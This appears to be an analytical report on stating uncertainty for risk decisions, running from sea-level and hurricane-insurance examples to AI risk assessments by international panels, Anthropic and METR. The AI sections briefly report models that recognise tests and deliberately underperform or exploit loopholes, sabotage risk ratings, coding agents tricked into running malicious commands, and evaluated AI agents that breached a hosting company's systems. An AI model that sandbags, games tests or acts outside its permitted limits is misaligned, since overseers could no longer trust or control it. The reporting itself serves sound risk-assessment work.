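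California's highest planning figure for sea-level rise went from 1.4 metres in 2013 to 3.1 in 2018, then down to 2.0 in 2024. Lipscomb and colleagues calculate that their standard would have moved it only from 1.4 to about 1.5. The California State Association of Counties complained in *Public Comment Period Open for Sea Level Rise Guidance* (2024) that the extreme scenario had caused "considerable challenges" for coastal planning. New Zealand avoided such swings by basing its main high-end scenario, now 1.1 metres, on medium-confidence projections. It uses low-confidence projections only for additional tests of long-lived developments and of plans to move people away from the coast.

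Researchers disagree about how much of this was due to DeConto and Pollard's 2016 paper. California based its 3.1 metres on a federal scenario of 2.5 metres of global rise. Chris Weaver, who worked on the federal report, told Lipscomb and colleagues that his team had chosen the 2.5 metres before DeConto and Pollard published. It came from an earlier projection that gave such a rise a probability of about 0.1 percent. Lipscomb and colleagues corrected their account but maintain that the 2016 paper made the scenario look far more probable to planners. They also point out that the scientists advising California named the paper as the most important reason for the 3.1 metres.

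Lipscomb and colleagues seem to share Hill's view that expensive decisions need well-supported beliefs, but they disagree with him about which belief needs the support. They ask for evidence that the sea could rise by 1.6 metres before anyone pays to prepare for it. Under Hill's rule, a planner may ignore a 1.6-metre rise only if she is confident enough to exclude it. If scientists can neither establish nor exclude such a rise, the standard set by Lipscomb and colleagues would favour the narrow box and a lower wall at the sewage works, while Hill's rule would favour the wide box and a higher wall.

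Lipscomb and colleagues think scientists can now rule out more than 1.5 metres of sea-level rise by 2100 with at least medium confidence. If they are right, a new wide box should be narrower than the one from 2021, and someone who follows Hill's rule should prepare for a smaller rise.

Several researchers objected to an early draft, and *Responses to Community Comments* includes their comments and the replies. Robert Kopp thought the draft rejected the whole field of decision making under deep uncertainty, which studies choices where experts can't agree on a model or on probabilities. He thought the real mistake was using such projections in methods designed for ordinary probabilities. Jeremy Bassis, a glaciologist, pointed out that there is also very little evidence for the rules in ice-sheet models that determine where ice breaks off, so the draft's standard, applied strictly, might exclude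 every sea-level projection. He added that models had not predicted the sudden break-up of the Larsen B ice shelf. Judy Lawrence, Marjolijn Haasnoot and Robert Lempert feared that planners would wait for certainty and act too late.

Lipscomb and colleagues replied that they had never meant planners to ignore low-confidence science, and they revised the paper to endorse its use in flexible plans. In their example, the builders of a levee designed to last 75 years might plan for 1 metre of rise and keep the option of reinforcing it for 1.5 metres. A new low-confidence paper claiming that 3 metres are possible could justify extending that option at little cost, but probably not buying a lot more land now. In practice, this is close to the sea wall with stronger foundations, so the dispute matters most where there is no inexpensive first step.

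The opposite danger is that readers never hear about a serious risk because scientists understand it poorly. An analysis of deep-ocean science in six recent IPCC reports, totaling 3,000 pages, found 219 major gaps in knowledge, including how the ocean's overturning circulation might change. Half of the gaps were biological. The analysis concludes that the emphasis on higher certainty in the IPCC's summaries leaves potentially significant risks from poorly studied parts of the climate system "shielded from view".

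Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) trace how the IPCC has tried to deal with this problem in *The Use of Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty in the IPCC*. They find that over 25 years the IPCC has increasingly used methods for deep uncertainty so that it can include relevant information in which it has less confidence. One result is the storyline, a physical account of how an extreme outcome could happen, which can be given without a probability. The sixth report presents its dashed line for sea level this way. Lempert and colleagues want the IPCC to use methods for deep uncertainty more in its current cycle.

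A storyline is useful for testing a plan, but it is hard to use with Hill's rule, which needs distributions. The sixth report's wide box is more helpful for applying the rule because it gives a range of probabilities for each sea-level height, including heights that depend on poorly understood ice processes.

### Combining the boxes into one distribution

Grandey and colleagues think the two boxes leave planners with too much to interpret. The sixth report has no "very likely" range for sea level, which makes it hard to plan anything that must almost never flood. They propose merging the four distributions into one, which they call a fusion.

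They assume that the medium-confidence methods are reliable about the middle of the distribution but underestimate its extremes. For each percentile p, the fusion F is a weighted average of two heights:

$$F(p) = w(p)\,M(p) + (1-w(p))\,B(p)$$

M is the average of the two medium-confidence distributions, and B is the outer edge of the wide box. Between the 17th and 83rd percentiles, the weight w on M is 1, so the result depends only on the medium-confidence methods. Outside that range, w falls linearly to 0 at the 0th and 100th percentiles. At the 95th percentile, for example, w is 0.05 divided by 0.17, or about 29 percent, and the weight on B is the other 71 percent.

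| | Median | Likely range | Very likely range | Chance of more than 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low emissions | 0.4 m | 0.3–0.6 m | 0.3–1.0 m | 4% |
| Very high emissions | 0.8 m | 0.6–0.9 m | 0.5–1.9 m | 16% |

The last column gives one probability for each scenario, so anyone who agrees with Broome that people should stick with expected value can use it. Under very high emissions, the city's expected loss from leaving its wall alone is 16 million, so raising it now for 30 million isn't worthwhile. The narrow box gave the same answer. The two answers agree because 1 metre is about the 84th percentile of the fusion, where the medium-confidence methods still have 94 percent of the weight. The ice cliff model and the expert study hardly affect this decision, but they would matter a good deal for a wall designed to withstand almost 2 metres.

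The fusion therefore depends on a judgement about how far to trust each method at each percentile. Scientists have to express that judgement as exact weights, whereas with nested sets they only have to put the sets in order. Grandey and colleagues chose their weights partly to match the IPCC's likely range, and they expect that an IPCC panel might struggle to agree on any. They recommend publishing the box or the separate distributions next to the fusion, so that users can see the disagreement it averages away. The fusion could also be used with nested sets, as the best estimate at the centre of a confidence ranking, with the wide box as a larger set around it.

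### Hurricane models and the price of insurance

In the sea-level projections, the IPCC assigned lower confidence to boxes that included more methods. In *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, Joe Roussos, Richard Bradley and Roman Frigg do the reverse, as Hill's theory requires, when they price hurricane insurance. Their study grew out of work with scientists at a large insurer based in Britain that covers property in the United States.

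Insurers usually buy their hurricane models from specialist firms. One leading firm, RMS, combines 13 models to predict how many hurricanes will reach the American coast. Some use past landfalls directly, while others first predict storms in the Atlantic and then estimate how many will reach land. The models are also based on different explanations for why hurricanes were rare in the 1970s and 1980s. One explanation is a natural cycle in ocean temperature, which could bring quiet years back. Another is cooling from particles in the atmosphere, mainly from volcanoes, in which case quiet years may not return. Models based on this second explanation predict more landfalls.

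The usual solution is to average the models, giving more weight to those that would have predicted past hurricanes best. But the main database has only about 300 storms, a third of them major, and there are many ways to score a model's predictions. British regulators also require insurers to limit their chance of ruin to once in 200 years, while usable records go back 120 years at most. Underwriters who distrust the average told Roussos and colleagues that they raise it, sometimes doubling it.

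To compare these methods, Roussos and colleagues invent an insurer with a single contract, which pays $100,000 if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale in 2021. The insurer must hold $100,000 in reserve, and raising that money costs 5 percent a year. If p is the probability of a strike, the lowest price that covers its costs is:

$$0.05 \times 100{,}000 + p \times 100{,}000$$

Ten invented models each provide an estimate of the probability. Ranked from best to worst past performance, their estimates are 0.70, 0.71, 0.68, 0.74, 0.76, 0.61, 0.83, 0.86, 0.91 and 0.92 percent. The insurer starts with the best model and adds the others one at a time in that order, which gives ten nested ranges.

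It then groups the ranges into confidence levels. The first plan is to count ranges with up to four models as low confidence, those with five to seven as medium and the rest as high. But the modellers distrust the eighth model, because its builders designed it for a different region. To keep any decision from depending on it, the insurer moves the range that ends with this model down to medium. Within each level, the insurer always uses the narrowest range:

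| Source of the probability | Probability of a strike | Lowest price |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 0.70% | $5,700 |
| Weighted average | 0.72% | $5,720 |
| Medium confidence | 0.68–0.76% | $5,760 |
| High confidence | 0.61–0.91% | $5,910 |
| Doubled average | 1.44% | $6,440 |

The contract is the insurer's whole business, so it could be ruined, but no lives are at risk. On a scale from 0 to 1, the insurer puts the stakes at 0.75. Its policy is to require low confidence for stakes below 0.6, medium from 0.6 to 0.9 and high above that. It therefore uses the medium range and, under maxmin, the highest probability in it, which gives a price of $5,760. (At low stakes, the approach would have produced a price slightly below the one from the average.)

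The medium-confidence price is 0.7 percent higher than the price based on the average and more than 10 percent lower than the price based on twice the average. These differences are small because most of each price is the cost of the reserve. If twenty contracts share that cost, the prices become $970 with the average, $1,010 with medium confidence and $1,690 with the doubled average. Sharing one reserve of $100,000 makes sense only if a single hurricane is unlikely to trigger many of the contracts, so they could hardly all be in Fort Lauderdale. If they were, the possible loss would be twenty times as large, which would probably justify requiring high confidence.

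Roussos and colleagues say the extra money in the doubled price is lost to unjustified caution. Their example supports "unjustified" better than "lost". Doubling gives a probability of 1.44 percent, well above the highest of the ten models' figures, and the underwriter has no principle for doubling instead of tripling. But if all ten models share a flaw, the insurer might need a range that extends beyond their estimates, and that range could include the doubled figure. Because the models and the insurer are invented, the example also can't show which method would earn more or prevent more bankruptcies.

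It does show how scientific doubts about a model can affect a decision without anyone quantifying them. The modellers only had to explain that they distrusted one model, and the insurer changed its levels. The change made no difference at these stakes, but at higher stakes it would have raised the price from $5,860 to $5,910.

For real models, the hardest step is building the nested ranges. If the insurer can identify a best model but can't reliably rank the others, Roussos and colleagues advise adding them in order of how close their results are to the best model's. If there is no best model, the insurer can start from the average, or fit a bell curve to all the results and use its central 50 percent, 80 percent and so on. If none of these methods is defensible, the insurer has only the full range of results to use.

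Roussos and colleagues think that real hurricane models probably can't be ranked reliably, for the same reasons that make the weighted average doubtful. The insurer would then have to order the models by closeness, which they acknowledge need not reflect how good a model is. A well-supported model with an unusual result could end up only in the high-confidence range, where it would affect only the insurer's largest decisions.

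## How AI risk assessments state their uncertainty today

Coastal planners and insurers can try out a rule like Hill's because published probabilities exist for sea levels and hurricanes. Organisations that assess AI risk have published many measurements of what AI systems can do, but they mostly describe possible harms in ordinary prose.

### The International AI Safety Report

At the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, governments asked for a shared scientific assessment of the most capable AI systems. They wanted a clear understanding of the risks so that institutions could "act in proportion to their severity and likelihood", according to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed to that edition, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, helped to run the secretariat.

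That purpose requires some idea of how likely each harm is, but the executive summary gives no probability for any harm and uses words such as "likely" and "plausible" without probability ranges.

One finding is that "general-purpose AI will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks". An IPCC reader would take "likely" to mean 66 to 100 percent, but it isn't clear what the percentage would apply to, because the finding includes neither a date nor a share of tasks. Someone could be nearly certain that AI will automate a tenth of office tasks by 2050 and doubt that it will automate half of them by 2028. The finding also has no confidence level, and the IPCC's convention that a missing level means at least high confidence doesn't apply to other organisations.

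Bengio and colleagues use words rather than numbers to describe economists' disagreement about AI's effect on jobs. Some economists expect new jobs to make up for the lost ones, while others think employment and wages could fall significantly. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the report similarly cautions that experts' views on the likelihood of loss of control vary widely. The highest and lowest estimates would be more useful to a decision maker than the word "widely", even if nobody could tell which was right.

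The finding about AI progress does have a date, 2030. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress between now and then could slow or plateau, continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically. But these possibilities cover practically everything that could happen. The finding fits a distribution that puts 90 percent probability on a slowdown as well as one that puts 90 percent on acceleration, so a set of distributions built from it would exclude almost nothing.

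Other parts of the report are more specific. They include four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), ranging from stagnation to acceleration, and forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, writes in a foreword that he wanted to help policymakers understand the range of outcomes "despite the uncertainty involved". The report's writers evidently don't object to numbers in principle, but the scenarios and forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, so a user would still have to work out how probable the harms are.

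In the summary, Bengio and colleagues are blunter about loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. They write that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks". A reader would probably put the probability that current systems will cause it close to zero and assume high confidence. Yet in the same paragraph they warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. If the finding depends on such tests, it deserves less confidence than its wording suggests.

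Another finding resembles Hill's reasoning. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they "could not exclude the possibility" that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. The finding doesn't include the probability they were trying to exclude. Showing that a probability is below 10 percent takes much less evidence than showing it is below 1 in 10,000.

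Bengio and colleagues grade their evidence roughly. They write that some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media, now have robust empirical evidence, while evidence about future capabilities comes from modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. This grading resembles the first step in choosing an IPCC confidence level, but it applies to whole topics, so two findings about the same risk get the same grade. Bengio and colleagues chose to concentrate on risks "where scientific understanding is thinnest", so finer grades would be particularly useful.

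### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. According to Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington, its 40 members serve from February 2026 to February 2029 and publish an annual report. United Nations University (2025) notes that people often compare the panel to the IPCC. Both assess research without prescribing policy, but the panel had full discretion over its first report, which did not need the line-by-line government approval used by the IPCC. Members did not have to endorse every point in the report.

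The panel released that preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans its first comprehensive report for 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). The news site CADE expects the comprehensive report to inform an intergovernmental meeting on AI in New York in May 2027.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) has no likelihood or confidence scale. The panel writes that as AI systems gain more freedom to act, "the risk of losing control of one or more AI agents grows significantly". (An AI agent is a system that plans and acts with little supervision.) The panel doesn't give a starting probability, so this finding would be true if the probability rose from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 or from 10 to 30 percent. The panel also warns that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", which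 would be true at any probability above zero.

There are plenty of percentages in the report, but they are mostly measurements. For example, attackers tricked widely used coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84 percent of attempts. To estimate the probability of damage from such an attack, a company would need three figures:

$$P(\text{damage}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt}) \times P(\text{damage} \mid \text{success})$$

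The 84 percent is an estimate of the middle one only, and "up to" means that it comes from the most successful case.

The most specific forecasts concern productivity. The panel cites a survey of economists, AI researchers and other forecasters whose median productivity forecast for the United States in 2030 is about 1.2 percent a year, or 1.9 to 2.0 percent if AI advances rapidly. The main text describes the 1.2 percent as AI's contribution to total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital), but a footnote describes it as total factor productivity growth, which would also include gains from other causes.

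The panel also cites a conservative estimate that AI will add less than 1 percent to productivity over ten years. If AI alone added 1.2 percent a year, the total after five years would be about 6 percent, far above that estimate. If the 1.2 percent includes all other sources of growth, the two forecasts may well be compatible.

According to the same footnote, the experts disagree mostly within scenarios, because even when they assume the same rate of progress, they disagree about how the economy would absorb AI. Reporting one median for each scenario therefore leaves out most of the disagreement. Giving a distribution for each scenario would require reporting the spread around its median as well.

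Near the end, the panel lists examples of areas where it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", including AI's effects on jobs, the use of AI by non-state groups to make biological or chemical weapons, and whether governance measures work. For jobs, it reports that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15 percent relative to other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect. IPCC authors would have to rate the evidence and the agreement separately in a case like this, but the panel's list has only one grade. Because the list contains only examples, a reader can't infer that the panel is confident about topics it leaves out, such as loss of control.

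In September, the panel returned to loss of control after AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the United Nations' announcement of the panel's brief, defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably steer, limit or stop an autonomous AI system. The panel separates what the incident showed from what more capable agents might do later. It does not predict severe loss of control, but it also doesn't treat uncertainty about that outcome as evidence that the systems will stay controllable.

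Readers can easily mistake a missing probability for a low one. But under Hill's rule, a body that makes no prediction hasn't ruled anything out. If the stakes are high, the user has to work with a range of 0 to 100 percent or find another source.

Loss of control would also have a different probability under each of the two definitions. If people stop an AI system by luck, the case may count under the panel's definition because they couldn't stop it reliably, but it wouldn't count under the International AI Safety Report's definition because they did regain control. The definitions differ even though Bengio is a chair of both bodies.

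Findings in this field can also go out of date within months. In February, the International AI Safety Report concluded from evidence published before December 2025 that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. By September, Bengio was saying that the three conditions researchers had long warned about (a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it) had come together in a real system. The two statements use different definitions, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but anyone still relying on the first in September needed to know how old its evidence was.

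### Anthropic's risk ratings

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, publishes reports on the risks from its own systems. They contain something closer to a likelihood scale than either international report does. These are some of its ratings:

| Subject | Rating |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (2025) | Very low but not negligible |
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Very low but not negligible |
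| Overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings (August 2026) | Low, previously very low |

Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the first rating means the models pose no "significant risk" of autonomous actions that "contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". The explanation gives no number for "significant" or "significantly" and no date for "later".

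Ratings such as "very low" have an order, so readers can follow changes over time, but each rating covers a wide range of risk. When Anthropic rated Mythos Preview, it judged the risk higher than before but still called it very low, so a reader who saw only the rating would miss the increase.

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* divides its argument about sabotage into numbered claims. One covers what to expect from experience with earlier models and from Anthropic's training methods, and another covers the results of tests for harmful goals. This shows what a rating depends on in more detail than an IPCC confidence level would. But such claims are difficult to combine without numerical probabilities. Suppose that sabotage requires a harmful goal, the ability to hide it and an opportunity to act, and that a reviewer rates each of these "low", given the ones before it. If "low" means 1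 to 10 percent, the probability of all three together is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. If "low" has no numerical definition, nobody can check whether three "low" claims justify a "very low" conclusion.

In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings because of recent cybersecurity incidents, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes a different kind of change in the rating for automated research and development, the danger that AI could cause a catastrophe by taking over research in some field. The rating stayed at "low", but with noticeably less conviction, partly because Anthropic's best tests had become too easy for its models. (METR gives the February rating as "very low", so the blogger may be wrong that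 it stayed the same, unless Anthropic changed it in a revised version.)

If the blogger's description is right, Anthropic became less confident in its risk estimate, but the estimate stayed the same. The IPCC rates confidence on a separate scale, so it would have kept the likelihood term and lowered the confidence level. Because Anthropic has only one scale, it can report the change only in the surrounding text, where someone comparing just the ratings will not see it.

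The blogger also found that Anthropic had revised an earlier judgement about chemical and biological weapons. For eleven months, Anthropic hadn't noticed a gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. A confidence level can show readers how much a rating depends on one safeguard working as intended, though it can't protect against a mistake that nobody knows about.

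### What METR's reviews add

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviews some of these reports and can see material that the public can't. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. But it considered several of the supporting claims weak, and would have been less confident if the model had not already been in use for weeks without trouble.

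This is close to a confidence statement in the IPCC's sense, because METR separates the rating from the evidence for it and names the evidence that mattered. A few weeks without a serious incident are good evidence against frequent incidents but poor evidence against rare ones. Suppose a model has the same chance of causing a serious incident in every week of use. If that chance were 50 percent, the probability of four weeks without an incident would be only 6 percent. If it were 5 percent, the probability would be 81 percent. The absence of observed incidents also can't rule out sabotage that nobody would have noticed.

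METR was more critical of another part of Anthropic's work. In February, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable model automating research and development was very low. METR said in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that it did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. The risk may still have been very low. But under Hill's rule, someone who accepted METR's verdict shouldn't use the rating for decisions that require high confidence, though it might be good enough for smaller ones.

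Readers also have to check which version of a report a review covers. METR reviewed the 11 February version of the sabotage report and then a version Anthropic shared on 3 March. For the section on automated research, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review in May and expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly.

METR has also made its own assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot study of "rogue deployments", in which AI agents inside a company would operate outside its control. The findings cover 16 February to 16 March 2026. These dates don't show when a harm might happen, which a decision maker would need to know to compare the cost of a safeguard with the loss it could prevent.

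### What readers cannot check

Anthropic removes some text from the public versions of its risk reports because it could help people misuse AI or would reveal commercially sensitive information. The first reason is strong, since a detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard might increase the risk. But removing the text leaves the public with a rating and only part of the case for it.

The IPCC assesses published research, so a sceptical reader can look up the studies behind a confidence level. For Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, the public has to rely on METR, which saw the full text and discussed the redactions in its reviews. In its own pilot study, METR states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. A reader who trusts METR can therefore judge those conclusions from the published evidence.

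Companies also choose what to test and what to report, so redactions are only part of the problem. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi was grateful for how much Anthropic had disclosed in August and found the report moderately reassuring, but only on the assumption that the company wasn't silently leaving out the worst. The UN panel has the same worry about the whole industry, because companies largely design the methods for evaluating their own safety and government experts mostly see the test data developers choose to share.

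Someone inside the company, a reviewer with access and an ordinary reader have seen different evidence, so they could reasonably hold different ranges of probabilities at the same confidence level. If unpublished tests make Anthropic and METR confident that a risk is below 1 percent, a reader who hasn't seen the tests may be equally confident only that it is below 5 percent. How much wider the reader's range should be depends on how far the reader trusts the people who have seen the tests.

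### How close the findings come to a usable form

For use with nested sets, a finding should have a defined outcome and date, a probability range, a grade for the evidence behind it and, ideally, ranges at more than one confidence level. The main findings compare as follows:

| Main findings of | Outcome and date | Probability | Grade for the evidence | More than one confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
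| International AI Safety Report (executive summary) | Broad outcomes, with 2030 as a date for AI progress | None for harms | Prose description for each topic | No |
| UN panel (preliminary report) | 2030 for productivity, no dates for harms | Medians for productivity, none for harms | List of topics without confident conclusions | No |
| Anthropic (ratings) | Named models and dangers, no date for the harm | "Very low" or "low" | Numbered supporting claims | No |
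| METR (reviews of Anthropic) | Same as Anthropic's | Opinion on Anthropic's rating | Verdict on how well the argument supports the rating | No |

The last column is no surprise, as even the IPCC rarely gives ranges for the same event at two confidence levels.

Anthropic's ratings look the most usable, but they are for risk, which normally combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A "low" risk might be a fairly probable minor harm or a very improbable disaster. Hill's rule requires probability and severity separately, because the size of the possible loss determines which set of probabilities to use.

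"Low" can also suggest that the risk is low enough to go ahead, which is a decision about how cautious to be. Hill leaves that decision to policymakers, but here the company both rates the risk and makes the decision. The UN panel notes that developers set their own thresholds for restricting a model, with no standard evaluation or outside verification.

### Arguments about using IPCC-style terms for AI

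In its preliminary report, the UN panel doesn't explain why it leaves out probabilities for harms, but its account of AI testing suggests some reasons. Models may have memorised the answers to public tests, and they score almost perfectly on a growing number of them. They may also recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it, so even many reassuring results could be misleading. These are good reasons both to distrust a precise probability and to report a wide range or low confidence instead. The IPCC's vocabulary makes that uncertainty easier to see than a paragraph of caveats does.

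Both international bodies also describe an "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act early, they may choose the wrong measures, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may act too late. Confidence levels seem well suited to this problem because a government that knows a finding has low confidence can still use it to justify a cheap precaution, and require stronger evidence before doing something expensive or hard to reverse.

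Many of the outcomes, however, are vague. "Loss of control", with its two definitions, is the kind of ill-defined outcome that the InterAcademy Council warned the IPCC about. Calling it "unlikely" would make the finding look more precise, but readers still wouldn't know which outcome was meant.

Speed is also a problem. The UN panel published its September brief as an advance unedited version, only weeks after the summer's incident. IPCC authors have years for each report and still disagree about what their terms mean, so a panel working this quickly would probably apply those terms even less consistently.

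Sometimes an organization can take a precaution without estimating whether it is needed. Anthropic's policy ties safeguards to what its models can do, but the company was finding it hard to tell whether a new model had crossed one of the policy's thresholds. It committed to writing a sabotage report for every future model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments" of capabilities. This is sensible when the precaution is only a report, but if the precaution were to withhold a model from release, somebody would have to judge whether the danger justified withholding it.

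The IPCC's scale may also be too coarse for the worst outcomes. Its lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0 to 1 percent. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and a safeguard that prevents it costs $1 billion. Someone who maximises expected value would buy the safeguard at a probability of 1 percent, where the expected loss is $10 billion, but not at 1 in 100,000, where it is $10 million. Both probabilities are "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, so an AI risk assessment that used the scale unchanged could describe the probability correctly and still not help anyone decide whether to buy the safeguard.

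## What an AI risk finding would need to contain for such a rule to use it

The main AI assessments attach no probability ranges to harms, but one survey on biological risk came close to producing findings that Hill's rule could use. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters estimated how probable it is that people will cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert's answer depended on what AI could do and which safeguards were in place:

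| Conditions | Probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No added assumptions | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but AI companies stop users from bypassing safeguards and the law requires screening of synthetic DNA orders | 0.4% |

These forecasts have a defined outcome, a date and stated conditions. But 0.4 percent is only the median of the experts' answers, and a government can't tell from it whether they could rule out 4 percent, or how firmly.

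### The minimum contents

A finding that Hill's rule can use needs at least:

- an outcome that someone can check afterwards
- the period in which it might happen
- the conditions, such as what the AI system can do, who has access to it and which safeguards are in place
- a probability range at two or more confidence levels, with the basis for each

The finding would need to define its outcome carefully. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance that this would happen by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already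 released the models. A reader told only that governments will probably restrict AI models might well have counted it.

The period matters because small probabilities add up. If the probability of an epidemic is 0.3 percent every year, it is about 1.5 percent over five years.

Researchers have already designed parts of such a format. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) asks assessors to choose one of nine likelihood levels for each scenario over a set period, and to record their assumptions and the quality of their evidence. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) uses probability intervals, such as a 25 to 50 percent chance that a model gives inaccurate information, and a statement of how strong the assessors' knowledge is. A decision maker can use that statement to decide whether to go ahead or gather more data. Even a careful team may have to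 report that little is known, so the statement doesn't grade the assessors' work.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) instead proposes expressing confidence as a number. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. In the paper's example, the main claim is that deploying an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", and confidence is the probability that the argument adequately supports this claim. This number may help a reviewer, but it can't replace the probability ranges, because being 95 percent confident in the argument doesn't mean that the probability of an attack is 5 percent. The word "unacceptable", like Anthropic's "low", also implies a decision about how cautious to be.

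### A small release and a large one

Suppose an assessment body publishes the following finding about a new AI agent. All the details and numbers are invented.

| Part of the finding | Content |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Attackers use a flaw in the agent to take over its customers' accounts |
| Period | The first 12 months after release |
| Conditions | The current version, with a person approving every payment |
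| Medium confidence | 0–1%, because two teams of testers found no such flaw |
| High confidence | 0–5%, allowing for flaws that testers have missed in similar products |

The developer can release the agent to 1,000 customers or to 1 million. The small release gains 1 if there is no attack and loses 50 if there is one. The large release gains 1,000 or loses 50,000. Not releasing the agent is worth 0. With p for the probability of an attack:

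$$V_{\text{small}} = (1-p) \times 1 - p \times 50, \qquad V_{\text{large}} = (1-p) \times 1{,}000 - p \times 50{,}000$$

The lowest value of each release comes from the top of the range:

| | Medium confidence (p up to 1%) | High confidence (p up to 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small release | 0.49 | −1.55 |
| Large release | 490 | −1,550 |

If the developer accepts medium confidence for losses up to 100 and requires high confidence above that, it goes ahead with the small release but not the large one. If the report gave only the medium-confidence range, the large release would appear to be worth at least 490, and readers couldn't tell that the decision changes at high confidence. The developer would hold back the small release too if it had only the high-confidence range.

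Both releases break even when p is 1 in 51, or just under 2 percent. The developer therefore knows that, before a large release, more testing would have to show with high confidence that p is below 2 percent.

The example assumes that an attack is equally probable for both releases, but a million accounts would probably attract more capable attackers, so a real report might need a separate finding for each release size. A thousand small releases of the same agent would share its flaws, so the developer should treat them as one large release.

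### Forecasts that differ by orders of magnitude

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI debated it at length, but their views hardly converged. The concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent.

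Estimates of nearer dangers vary just as much. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) to estimate the probability of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3 percent, but a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005 percent and another quarter were at or above 1 percent.

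Survey estimates differ partly because surveys define catastrophe differently. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent probability of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations took no further precautions. Forecasting tournaments had produced figures of 0.01 to 0.35 percent for the same date. But one of those tournaments counted only events that kill about 800 million people, while Saeri and colleagues counted 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a harm such as the worldwide collapse of democracy.

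The averages are hard to compare with other estimates because one heading covers so many outcomes. In the survey that asked about release restrictions, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event occurs, there is a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031, which implies a chance of roughly 16 percent by that year. Yet the experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues gave a 21.5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030 from dangerous AI capabilities alone, with a threshold for deaths 20,000 times as high. They may have been thinking of political harms, or they may have been more worried in general. A probability for each outcome would help to distinguish these explanations.

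Better definitions won't remove all the disagreement. What remains should widen the ranges, but people can still report them. A wide range may not affect the decision. For the invented agent, 0.005 percent and 1 percent are both below the break-even point, so people who disagreed by a factor of 200 could still agree to release it. But for existential catastrophe, 0.12 percent and 20 percent are on opposite sides of the break-even point for many precautions.

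Nobody knows which forecasters are best at estimating long-term risk, so the range can't be narrowed by listening only to them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored forecasts on 38 short-term questions from a 2022 tournament. Accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk.

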